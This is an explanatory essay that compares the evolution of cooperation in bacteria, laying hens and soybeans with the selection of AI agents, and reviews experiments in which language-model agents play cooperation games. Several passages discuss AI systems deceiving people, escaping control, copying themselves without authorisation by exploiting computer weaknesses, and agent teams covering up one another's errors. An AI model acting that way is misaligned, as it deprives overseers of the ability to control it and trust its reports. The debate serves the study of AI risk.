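Jiricny, Molin and colleagues (2014), in *Loss of Social Behaviours in Populations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Infecting Lungs*, compared bacteria from 16 patients with 11 strains from outside the lung. The longer an infection had lasted, the less the bacteria made of both pyoverdine and the protein-digesting enzymes they release to obtain food. Their tendency to live in biofilms, which are layers of cells attached to a surface, did not change significantly, so the bacteria did not lose every form of cooperation.

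Andersen, Ghoul and colleagues (2018), in *Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation*, reconstructed the order of events by analysing 551 samples from 64 patients. They could do this because Danish doctors had stored bacteria from the same patients year after year. The order is hard to infer by comparing different patients.

Cooperation often increased before it declined. In 25 of 45 lineages from young patients, some bacteria came to make over 30% more pyoverdine than the first arrivals. Non-producers later appeared in 8 of 24 lineages with these heavy producers, compared with 4 of 21 without them. The numbers are small, but the difference was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how long they had followed each lineage. The difference also makes sense in theory, because a non-producer uses fewer resources than its neighbours, and this advantage grows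 as they make more pyoverdine.

Cooperation sometimes persisted. In one strain that had spread among patients, three lineages still made pyoverdine after more than 30 years. Thick mucus may have helped preserve this cooperation by keeping pyoverdine near the cells that made it, where close relatives were most likely to use it.

Hamilton's rule from section 3 predicts that this matters. West and Griffin report that in laboratory populations, cooperators repeatedly win when relatedness is high and cheats win when it is low. They estimate that average relatedness in natural populations of this species is about 0.8, which is enough for cooperation to spread if its benefit is more than 1.25 times its cost. They suspect relatedness is lower in the lung.

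### From a public good to a private substitute

After non-producers took over, some of the bacteria got iron by taking up more haem, the iron-containing part of the molecule that carries oxygen in blood. A cell absorbs haem directly through its own receptor and releases nothing that a neighbour could exploit. Andersen and colleagues call this change privatisation.

Mutations that increase haem uptake appeared in 15 of 26 lineages with no pyoverdine in their surroundings, but in only 1 of 47 where pyoverdine was still available. In 13 of the 15, samples showed that pyoverdine had disappeared first, and in the other two the order was unclear.

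A laboratory test suggests why the bacteria don't switch to haem uptake before cheats win, even if cheats can't exploit it. Andersen and colleagues compared two strains that differed only in one of these mutations. The mutant grew better at a low concentration of haem (2.5 micromolar) but worse at 5 and 10 micromolar, concentrations that also occur in patients. Too much iron is toxic, so taking up more haem helps the bacteria only in certain conditions.

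West and Griffin consider haem uptake less efficient than pyoverdine, so this substitute may leave the population worse off, unlike the hermit crabs' shells in section 1. In the AI example of the shared supplier audit, the equivalent would be four buyers who stop sharing audits and each pay for a less thorough one.

### Telling cheating from disuse

Pyoverdine production could decline because free riders outcompeted the bacteria that made it, or because the bacteria no longer needed it. The two explanations predict different changes in the rest of the cell.

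| Part of the cell | If pyoverdine had become useless | If non-producers were free riding | What the samples contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyoverdine receptor, with producers nearby | Non-producers have no reason to keep it | Non-producers keep it | Non-producers had kept it |
| Pyoverdine receptor, with no producers left | Cells can lose it | Cells can lose it | Many cells had lost it |
| Other ways to obtain iron | No need for more | Cells need more of them | Many had increased haem uptake |

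The evidence on receptors comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. It covered over 500 bacterial cultures and about 240 years of infection, according to Popular Science's *The Microbial Economics of Cheating in Cystic Fibrosis*. A receptor takes resources to make, so bacteria that didn't produce pyoverdine but kept the receptor were probably still benefiting from other cells' pyoverdine.

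West and Griffin's main evidence is that the bacteria switched to taking iron from haem. They argue that the cells would not have done this if they no longer needed to collect iron. This rules out that iron had become plentiful, but pyoverdine could still have become useless for another reason. As an infection damages the lung, more haem may leak into the mucus, and more of the remaining iron is in a chemical form that pyoverdine does not collect. Bacteria might then change their source of iron without any cheating. *Building the microbiome in health and disease* proposes more broadly that bacteria benefit from many released products early on, when these alter the lung, and stop needing them once the lung has changed.

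Andersen and colleagues reply that lung damage should then lead to greater haem uptake in any long-lasting infection, yet lineages that still made pyoverdine had not increased their haem uptake even after more than 30 years. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because some patients may have bled more than others, and their bacteria could have had less need for pyoverdine and more haem to collect. But bleeding would not explain why non-producers kept the pyoverdine receptor only while producers were around, so this pattern is the best evidence for cheating.

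Researchers can't add cheats to some patients' lungs and not others', but they have run a similar experiment in mice. They infected the mice with normal *P. aeruginosa* and a cheat that lacked the signalling system for coordinating public goods. The cheat lost to normal cells at high relatedness but won at low relatedness. Free riding can therefore determine which bacteria spread inside a living host, although this experiment tested signalling, not iron.

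### How far bacteria can stand in for AI agents

The experiments with bacteria are a good model for studying selection among AI agents. A researcher could start 12 populations of agents from the same prompt, change one condition in half of them, and test all the descendants in a situation new to them. The new situation matters because the soft-agar populations spread well across their plates, and their loss became apparent only when they were starved. Similarly, agents selected for inexpensive routine work might complete every order and still be unable to cope when a supplier fails. Whether they lost that ability could depend on what the routine work required, just as the bacteria's ability to form fruiting bodies was preserved on hard agar but not on soft agar.

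An agent that doesn't contribute to a particular task is not necessarily a free rider. West and Griffin point out that some bacterial populations divide the work, with certain cells making an enzyme for the rest. Similarly, in a team of AI agents, a writer that never checks sources may be doing its job if another agent checks them.

Bacteria are a poor guide to deliberate cheating. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* notes that every known *M. xanthus* cheat cooperates less whatever its partners do, and that nobody has demonstrated one that holds back only with certain partners. An AI agent, however, can reserve careful work for customers who check it.

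AI agents and their operators also have protections that bacteria lack. Operators can notice failing orders and change the agents' instructions, whereas bacterial cheats cannot foresee that they are about to crash their population. Agents and operators can sign contracts that penalize bad work and ask a stranger's former partners for references. Enforcement is rare among bacteria, and one of the best examples is carried out by their hosts, legumes, which cut off supplies to root bacteria that stop providing nitrogen.

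The philosopher Saira Khan argues in *The Limits of Our Explanation* (2024) that nobody has adequately explained how *M. xanthus* keeps hunting cooperatively despite cheats that exploit its fruiting bodies. She thinks standard models of cooperation leave out too much about an organism's environment and genes.

Lost cooperation is much easier to restore in AI agents than in bacteria. Phoenix arose from a chance mutation in a cheat that cooperators had kept alive. An operator can reinstall an earlier model in an afternoon, provided someone saved a copy and notices that the new model has lost a capacity.

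## Selection by people: hens, legumes and the breeding of AI

Companies choose which AI models to keep, retrain and sell, much as farmers choose which animals and plants to breed. Nobody made such choices for the Hawaiian crickets or for the bacteria in patients' lungs. Evidence from farms suggests that breeders can breed out a social capacity without intending to, and in one experiment a breeder restored such a capacity within a few generations.

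### Hens that lay well at their neighbours' expense

Laying hens that share a cage may peck out one another's feathers, and the pecking can turn into cannibalism. A farmer who wants more eggs might breed from the hens that lay the most. But according to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2023), the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, so breeding from them can reduce the total number of eggs. Restraint is the costly social capacity here, because a hen that leaves its neighbours alone lays fewer eggs than it could.

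William Muir, an animal scientist at Purdue University, selected whole cages instead. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) describes how he housed the offspring of each father together in nine-bird cages, then kept or rejected each family based on the group's performance. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. It was then similar to that of unselected hens housed alone, where no cage mates could injure them. Tiokhin and colleagues add that egg production rose from 91 to 237, presumably in part because more hens lived long enough to lay.

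Cannibalism depends heavily on light, crowding and climate, so better conditions could partly explain a fall in deaths over several years. They are less likely to be the whole explanation because, in the seventh generation, Muir's hens had significantly better plumage than an unselected line and a commercial line when all three were kept in shared cages.

### Direct and social effects

Breeders explain results like these by dividing an animal's genetic influence in two. The direct effect is what its genes do to its own performance, and the social effect is what they do to the performance of each group mate. In a group of *n* animals, each animal affects *n* − 1 others, so

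total effect = direct effect + (*n* − 1) × social effect

Suppose a calm hen in a calm cage lays 200 eggs. An aggressive hen lays 20 more because it gets more food, but it makes each of its eight cage mates lay 5 fewer. Its total effect on the cage's output is 20 − 8 × 5, or −20 eggs.

| Aggressive hens in the cage | Each aggressive hen lays | Each calm hen lays | The cage lays |
|---|---|---|---|
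| 0 | – | 200 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 210 | 185 | 1,740 |
| 6 | 195 | 170 | 1,680 |
| 9 | 180 | – | 1,620 |

In every mixed cage, the aggressive hens lay 25 more eggs than the calm ones. A farmer who always breeds from the best individual layers therefore ends up with only aggressive hens, which lay 180 eggs each instead of 200. If the farmer instead breeds from the best cages, aggression declines.

The farmer could also house relatives together. If cage mates have relatedness *r*, as in Hamilton's rule (section 3), an aggressive hen lays on average 20 − 40*r* more eggs than a calm one, so aggressive hens no longer lay more once *r* reaches one half. Ellen and colleagues show that with clones (*r* = 1), even selecting the best individuals always moves the population in the intended direction.

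They also used genetic data from real hens to predict how one generation of selection for survival would change the hens' average lifespan. These are the predictions for crossbred hens:

| Cage mates | Breeding from the longest-lived hens | Breeding from the longest-lived cages |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −8.1 days | +10.5 days |
| Half sisters | 0 | +17.5 days |
| Full sisters | +8.1 days | +24.1 days |

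In the crossbred hens, the longest-lived birds tended to shorten the lives of others. In purebred hens, selecting unrelated individuals should add 9.7 days, almost exactly as much as selecting whole cages, because long-lived purebreds did not tend to harm their neighbours. Mink differ from both, since those that bite more also get bitten more. So individual selection damages a social capacity only when the best performers gain at their neighbours' expense, which breeders have to measure.

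Muir's hen experiment did not include a line bred from the best individuals, so it cannot show that this method would have failed under the same conditions. Better evidence comes from his later work with Japanese quail, which he kept in groups of 16 and selected for body weight. After six generations, quail selected for their effect on both their own weight and their groupmates' weight were significantly heavier and died slightly less often. Quail selected only for their effect on their own weight became slightly lighter, though not significantly, and died more often. In flour beetles, individual selection for a larger population produced a smaller one in the next generation.

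Commercial breeders have found it harder to get such large gains. In one trial, a company kept its breeding hens in single cages and judged them by the survival of relatives in family cages. Hens selected for long life outlived unselected ones by 13 days in the first generation, lived 12 days less in the fifth, and outlived them by 19 days in the sixth. Selection was weak because the company had to choose parents before most deaths had occurred. An AI company that replaces its models every few months could have the same difficulty selecting against faults that take a year to appear.

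Breeders who selected hens by counting pecks reduced feather pecking in three generations, but watching hens takes too long for a commercial farm. Counting pecks also ignores inherited differences in how likely a hen is to become a victim. Survival in a shared cage reflects both pecking and the likelihood of being a victim, and breeders can measure it without watching who pecks whom.

### Soybeans that sort good partners from bad

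In the hen example, the farmer measures eggs but credits them to the wrong cause. Plant breeders may have lost a social capacity by not measuring it. Legumes such as soybeans, peas and clover form small root nodules in which bacteria called rhizobia turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In return, the plant feeds the bacteria sugars. Some rhizobia take the sugars but provide little nitrogen. Plants can respond with sanctions, giving those bacteria fewer resources and the productive ones more.

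*Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions* (Pérez-Jaramillo, Mendes and Raaijmakers, 2015) describes an experiment in which Toby Kiers and colleagues grew six soybean varieties, representing 60 years of breeding, with a mixture of effective and ineffective rhizobia. The newer varieties produced less seed than the older ones and fell further short of the yield they could have reached with effective rhizobia.

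This suggests that newer soybeans are worse at sanctioning bad bacteria, but the evidence covers only six varieties, and the yields do not show where in the process the plants failed. For instance, a newer variety might let in more bad bacteria to begin with but sanction them as well as older varieties do.

Relaxed selection would easily explain the loss. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation Symbiosis in Legumes*, point out that breeders paid little attention to what happened underground and developed modern varieties for heavily fertilised fields. A plant that gets its nitrogen from fertiliser loses little by feeding useless bacteria, so there is less selection to keep sanctions against them. Sanctions could also have disappeared by accident if the genes for them lay close to genes that breeders were selecting against.

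Other evidence is mixed. A comparison of 31 cultivated and 17 wild soybeans suggested that domestication had improved nitrogen fixation. The two findings are compatible, because a plant could get more nitrogen from a good partner and still be worse at distinguishing good partners from bad ones. Liu and colleagues emphasise that very few experiments have addressed the question.

The soybean gene variant *Rj4* may show that a defence lasts where plants need it. It blocks many strains of *Bradyrhizobium elkanii*, which provides little nitrogen and produces a compound that yellows the plant's leaves. About 63% of wild soybeans have the variant. Among cultivated soybeans, 66% have it in Southeast Asia, where the warm climate suits this bacterium, but only 27% in East Asia. This difference fits the vigilance threshold in section 3, where checking partners is worthwhile only if bad ones are common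 enough. But the figure is 16% in South Asia, which is also warm, so climate can't be the only cause. The variant might also persist because it protects against disease, in which case its effect on bad partners would be a side benefit.

Some maize varieties may have lost a chemical signal. When insects attack European maize or one of its wild relatives, the roots release a chemical that attracts tiny worms, which kill the insects. North American varieties do not release it, and Pérez-Jaramillo and colleagues say breeding is probably the cause.

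### What 33 years of fertiliser did to the bacteria

Fertiliser can also damage the partnership through the bacteria, which nobody is breeding. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with soil from six pairs of plots in Michigan. In each pair, one plot had received nitrogen fertiliser since 1989 and the other had received none. In 2022 the researchers took 48 soil samples, mixed them with water and added them to pots of clover seedlings. They gave the seedlings no nitrogen, so the plants depended on the bacteria for it.

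After eight weeks, clover that had received soil from the fertilised plots weighed 55% less above ground. Two changes in the bacteria contributed. The first was ecological, a change in which species were present. The clover's main partner was about a third as common in the fertilised soil, while other rhizobia had become more common. The second was an evolutionary change in the genes for partnership, which rhizobia carry on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can pass from one bacterium to another. A version of these genes that makes rhizobia poor partners was over 28 times more common in the nodules of plants that had received fertilised soil.

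The ecological change had an estimated effect of 0.44 standard deviations on plant weight, and the evolutionary change had an effect of 0.25. The two effects did not differ significantly, and the evolutionary effect fell just short of the usual significance threshold (*P* = 0.069). Bedwell and colleagues also could not confirm that the clover's main partner was the species carrying the poor plasmids. In the field, the plants may have let bad partners spread by sanctioning them less, but the experiment did not test this. Other plants may have crowded out the clover, or rival bacteria may have outcompeted its partner.

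The same two kinds of change could occur among AI agents. If checking declined across a marketplace, one supplier might have rewritten its agents to check less, or customers might have moved to another supplier whose agents never checked. A market-wide survey would show the same decline either way, but the remedy would differ. Restoring an old prompt would help in the first case. In the second, careful agents would still be on sale, but customers would need a reason to choose them.

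Fertiliser might also have an AI counterpart, such as a marketplace that refunds every buyer whose supplier delivers bad work. Buyers' agents would then have little reason to drop bad suppliers, and suppliers would have less reason to do good work. If the refunds later stopped, buyers might have become worse at choosing partners, and the available partners might have become worse too.

### Is AI domesticated?

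Whether any of this applies to AI depends partly on who decides which systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich make this point in *The Selfish Machine?*, in response to Hendrycks's argument that competition will make AI selfish. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds have become meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. So the conditions alone do not predict which traits will spread.

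Boudry and Friederich define a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and as feral if it escapes that control. AI is domesticated in this sense, because companies decide which systems to develop and release. OpenAI built GPT-5, for example; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich also think AI development differs from ordinary Darwinian evolution because engineers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from rival lines.

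They do not think domesticated AI is necessarily safe. An army could breed AI systems for killing, just as people have bred vicious dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money.

Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, which the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published in April 2026. In their breeder scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. They warn that selfish replication in such environments reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple programs.

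They doubt, however, that breeding AI will stay as safe as breeding animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an article from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Farmers selected for traits that did not affect their control of the animals, but AI companies select for intelligence, which could make systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Loss of control would then be a correlated trait, in the sense used in section 1. Imperfect attempts to stop AI systems from reproducing would also favour the systems that evade them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

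### The exchange over breeders and ecosystems

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disputes the link between intelligence and loss of control. Programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for ability, and the computers now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. Boudry thinks a drive for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

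Müller and his co-authors also objected that domestication assumes central control. When anyone can download and modify a model, users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, while a platform later selects for engagement and a criminal for skill at attack. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without a central plan, and their differing preferences produced variety. In this view, an AI that a criminal selects for attacks is harmful because the criminal wanted it to be, not because of blind evolution.

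PNAS published a short version of Boudry's case in July 2026, together with a response, *Reply to Boudry*. In it, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without being told to, and have exploited weaknesses in the computers they ran on to do so without authorisation. They accept that evolution did not cause this, but think such copying makes an ecosystem scenario possible, and they want regulation before the danger becomes obvious.

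In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always judged by outward traits, since they shaped dogs for millennia without knowing genetics. He also contends that a language model in use has nothing to gain from deceiving people, because its future copying does not depend on whether the deception works. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how close AI is to going feral.

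Their terms are hard to apply to a real system, however. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore propose checking for five properties:

- whether the system can start new copies of itself
- whether prompts, memories or tools persist from one version to the next
- how new variants arise
- what makes some variants spread
- what the system can reach, such as websites or cloud computers

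They also want developers of high-impact agents to record where each prompt, memory and model came from. An investigator could then tell whether checking had declined because one line of agents changed or because another line replaced it.

### The farm cases as a test of both arguments

Hen breeding shows that people can control reproduction and still not get the traits they want. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects that systems that fail to do what we want will quickly die out. But consider a farmer who controlled which hens reproduced and counted each hen's eggs. An aggressive hen did exactly what the farmer seemed to want, while harming the other hens.

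The same could happen in a team of nine AI agents. Suppose that one agent skips its checks and finishes 10 more reports, but its errors spoil two reports for each of its eight teammates, so the team completes six fewer overall. A manager who ranks agents by their own output will copy the careless agent, even if the company tightly controls which agents run.

Boudry and Friederich could reply that their argument concerns selfishness and dominance over people, and that hens never became a threat to farmers. This reply is fair, but it also means the PNAS exchange settles little about cooperation between agents. Agents could become worse partners to one another while remaining obedient to their owners.

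Selecting hens for egg production could make them more violent. This supports the point made by Müller and his co-authors that selection for one trait can damage another, but it conflicts with their description of farm breeding, in which the selected traits were not linked to dangerous ones. The hens remained easy for people to control, which supports Boudry's view that one kind of bad behaviour need not bring an urge to escape.

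The soybean case supports Müller and his co-authors on testing. Breeders judged plants by outward traits, as Boudry says, and that may be why they missed the weakening of sanctions in well-fertilised fields. Rare failures are even easier to miss. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 jobs, a trial of 1,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of showing none, yet a million jobs would produce about 100 such mistakes. But Kiers and colleagues detected the soybeans' weakness by adding bad bacteria, and a developer could test agents with unreliable partners.

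Having many breeders protects a capacity only if they want different things. Medieval farmers needed different crops because their soils differed. AI customers who all compared price and speed would all neglect partner-checking, so it could be lost even if none of them intended to remove it. Boudry's point about deception is also weaker if customers copy whichever agent's reports look best, because agents that hide their errors would then be copied more often. Boudry could still call this breeding, even though the customers could not see which traits they were selecting.

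Muir's results support the hope behind the domestication argument. People controlled which hens reproduced, so they could change the selection rule once they understood the problem, and deaths fell sharply in four generations. Nobody could change the rule for feral agents.

### Where the comparison is weak

One farmer owns every hen in a cage and can discard them all. In an open market, the agents that work together often belong to rival companies, so no company can select the whole group. A customer could come close to the farmer's position by hiring complete teams and judging their joint results. Selection would then favour teams whose members help one another, though it might also favour teams that harm rival teams.

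Teams of AI agents could also cheat on the measure used to select them. Breeders can count eggs and dead hens themselves, but agents that report their own errors can cover for one another, so a manager who keeps the teams with the fewest reported errors may end up with the least honest ones. Someone outside the team therefore has to count the errors, which costs money.

In other respects, AI developers have an easier task than farmers. They can rewrite a prompt in a day. They can also fill a team with exact copies of one agent, in which case selecting individuals works as it would with cloned hens.

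These advantages could shrink if AI systems begin to design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people control which programs run but not which new programs an AI proposes. Muir could expect the offspring of a peaceful cage to be fairly peaceful because chicks usually resemble their parents. But a program that an AI has redesigned may differ greatly from its predecessor, in which case the predecessor's good record with partners would be much weaker evidence of how the new program will treat them.

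## Experiments that select language-model agents in cooperation games

Muir changed how hens treated one another by selecting which ones to breed. Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on language-model agents. The agents play a game in which helping others lowers the helper's payoff. Agents that earn more are copied more often, and the researchers track whether cooperation rises or falls.

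### A donor game over ten generations

In an early experiment of this kind, Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent began with 10 units. In every round the agents were paired at random, and one of each pair, the donor, could give up some of its units so that the other received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect the recipient to return the favour. But the donor could see what share of its units the recipient had last given away, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. Agents would finish the 12 rounds with 30,720 units on average if everybody always gave everything, and with 10 if nobody gave anything.

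Before playing, each agent wrote itself a one-sentence strategy. The six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then adapted those strategies to write their own. Only this information passed from one generation to the next, since all the agents in a run used the same unchanging model. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

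Average resources rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. They changed little overall with Gemini 1.5 Flash, where several runs improved before cooperation collapsed. In sample strategies from the first and tenth generations, Claude's opening gift grew from 40% of its units to 62%, while GPT-4o's shrank from 20% to 6%. These models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that the result can depend strongly on the model.

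The result also depended on luck, since Claude failed to build cooperation in two of its five runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their units in the failed runs, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails when initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to confirm this, because even if initial generosity had no effect, the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting averages one time in ten.

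In another version, donors could spend units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Claude's populations became richer, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's populations punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. The possibility of punishment might have encouraged Claude's agents to give more, but the cause is uncertain because they punished so rarely and results varied so much between runs.

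### Selection or biased rewriting?

The rise in cooperation with Claude looks like selection for generosity, but it could also be biased copying, because new agents rewrote the advice they received. In the terms of the Price equation from section 1, selection would mean that survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, and biased copying would mean that new agents were more generous than the survivors they learned from.

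Vallinder and Hughes looked at both in the best run of each model. More generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of Claude's run and in two of GPT-4o's. Random survival would favour the more generous agents in about five generations out of ten, so Claude's six are weak evidence of selection. They do suggest that giving was not much of a handicap, even though every gift makes the donor poorer. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors, while GPT-4o's were less generous. Much of the difference between the models could therefore come from how each one rewrites advice.

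A neutral control, in which the experimenters chose the six survivors at random and gave new agents the same instructions, would have helped to separate the two. Five such runs with Claude would have cost about $50. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule out biased rewriting, and Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition to their arithmetic market for this reason.

### One agent copied, one removed

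Exact copying avoids the problem. In a Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran described in 1958, the population stays the same size. At each step one agent is copied, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. An agent's chance of being copied is proportional to its payoff. With no new variants, a type that disappears cannot return, so the process ends when only one type is left.

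Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, used this process with 12 agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), then turned the strategies into computer programs. Each agent played 1,000 rounds against every other agent, using a program drawn at random from those with its attitude. A copy therefore inherited an attitude but not a particular strategy.

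The researchers could calculate the result of a neutral control without running one. If payoffs made no difference, each of the 12 agents would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole final population. A type that starts with four agents would then take over in a third of runs, and one that starts with eight in two thirds.

Willis and colleagues report payoffs that show how selection changes these odds. The table gives the average payoff per round for ChatGPT-4o's strategies in one of their conditions, calculated for two starting mixes. Each agent gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

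| Attitude | Four agents of each type | Eight aggressive, two cooperative, two neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2.08 | 1.94 |
| Cooperative | 2.47 | 1.94 |
| Neutral | 2.47 | 1.94 |

When the three types start in equal numbers, the first copy is aggressive about 30% of the time instead of 33%. This small disadvantage adds up over many steps, and aggressive agents took over in only 14 of 100 runs. When aggressive agents started with eight of the 12 places, all three types earned the same, and the aggressive type took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share. Cooperation can thus compete successfully in a mixed population but have no advantage where most agents are aggressive.

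Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) repeated the test with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each condition had 500 runs. Both studies used three prompts to ask for a strategy. The Default prompt described the game directly, the Refine prompt also told the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the Prose prompt presented the dilemma as a practical situation such as a trade negotiation. In some runs, each move had a 10% chance of switching to its opposite, to imitate mistakes.

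The next table shows how often aggressive agents took over. Each range covers all the combinations of model and prompt in a study.

| Starting mix | Expected without selection | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, no mistakes | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| Equal numbers, mistakes | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| Two thirds aggressive, no mistakes | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| Two thirds aggressive, mistakes | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

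With equal numbers and no mistakes, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of newer model and prompt. Neutral agents won most often in the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with the Default prompt. The margin for Claude was only four runs out of 500. Gemini's aggressive strategies cooperated with one another unusually often, 41% of the time, which may have helped the neutral agents.

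The count of 10 is less exact than it looks, because in four of the ten, cooperative agents led neutral ones by two percentage points or less, a gap that chance could easily produce in 500 runs. Neutral strategies also behaved much like cooperative ones, usually playing a form of tit-for-tat. The result for aggressive agents is firmer, because they won less often than their starting share would predict in all 12 combinations when there were no mistakes.

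Mistakes weakened this pattern by helping aggressive agents in all 12 combinations that started with equal numbers, perhaps because agents cannot easily tell a partner's accident from an attempt to exploit them. In the hardest condition, with mistakes and an aggressive majority, aggressive agents took over in 77% of Gemini 2.5 Flash runs with the Prose prompt and 73% with Refine. They took over in 70% of Gemini 3.1 Pro runs with Prose, though that result could still be due to chance. The Refine prompt also narrowed the payoff gap between aggressive and cooperative strategies for every model, so asking a model to improve its strategy can make aggression more competitive.

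### Larger groups and larger populations

In a two-player game, an agent can punish a partner that cheated it. But in the model of 512 users from section 1, many agents play together and see only how many of them cooperated in the last round, so an agent that stops cooperating hurts everyone in its group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tested three such games, using strategies that newer models wrote under either a selfish or a collective instruction. Users copied the model and instruction of users who earned more, and occasionally a user's model or instruction changed at random.

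Random changes were equally likely in both directions, so without selection the share of collective instructions would average 50%. The table shows their share after about 2,000 generations, along with welfare, which runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4: collective share | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective share | Groups of 64: welfare |
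|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Sparing a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The collective share rose above 50% only in the shared-resource game with groups of four, so selection worked against collective instructions in the other five cases. The public-good game illustrates why cooperation is harder in large groups. It doubles each contribution and divides the result equally among the members, so a contributor gets back half of what it put in when the group has four members, but only 3% when it has 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators. If half the users are cooperative, about 1 in 16 groups of four will be all cooperators, but practically no groups of 64 will be. All-cooperator groups earn so much that they can spread cooperation, even though selfish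 members do better within mixed groups.

A larger population can have the opposite effect if the groups stay small. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), groups of six agents contributed to a common fund over ten rounds. Each agent had 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the fund did not reach 120, a disaster might destroy everything the agents had kept. The types here were five whole models, and the researchers used the models' earnings in real mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if agents imitated higher earners.

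Within a group, whoever contributes less keeps more, whether or not the group reaches its target. When the population was a single group of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. With a 90% risk of disaster, selection made groups less likely to reach the target. Groups of the selected models reached it 47% of the time, compared with 76% for the neutral baseline, a model picked at random.

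In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. This model almost always contributed exactly its fair share. A single Qwen agent among five Gemini agents made the group miss its target in 19 of 30 games. The Qwen agent still did better than its teammates, but not necessarily better than agents in successful groups. The switch to Gemini already occurred in populations of seven or eight agents. It disappeared under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models, and at low risk selection favoured Qwen in both populations.

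This fits the hen experiments, in which the result depended on whether hens competed within a cage or whole cages competed with each other. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel and others in which prompts evolved towards defection under individual selection but remained cooperative under group selection.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Replicator dynamics describes selection in a population so large that chance plays no part. Types that earn more than the average grow, and types that earn less shrink:

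d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of type *i*, *f*ᵢ is what it earns against the current mix, and *f̄* is the population's average earnings. In the game from section 1, if half the agents are careful, careful agents earn 0.5 and careless ones 1.5, so the average is 1. The careful share shrinks, changing at a rate of 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25. If all types earned the same, no share would change, so the starting mix is the mix expected without selection.

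*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to five language models, one of them both with and without reasoning. The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a game of trust, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. The study then added different arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile. Players could face the same partner repeatedly, or change partners and see records of past behaviour. They could hand their decision to a mediator, a program that might cooperate only if everyone used it. Or they could sign a contract that made payments between players depend on what they did.

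A contract can remove the dilemma. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner earns 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, an agent earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does.

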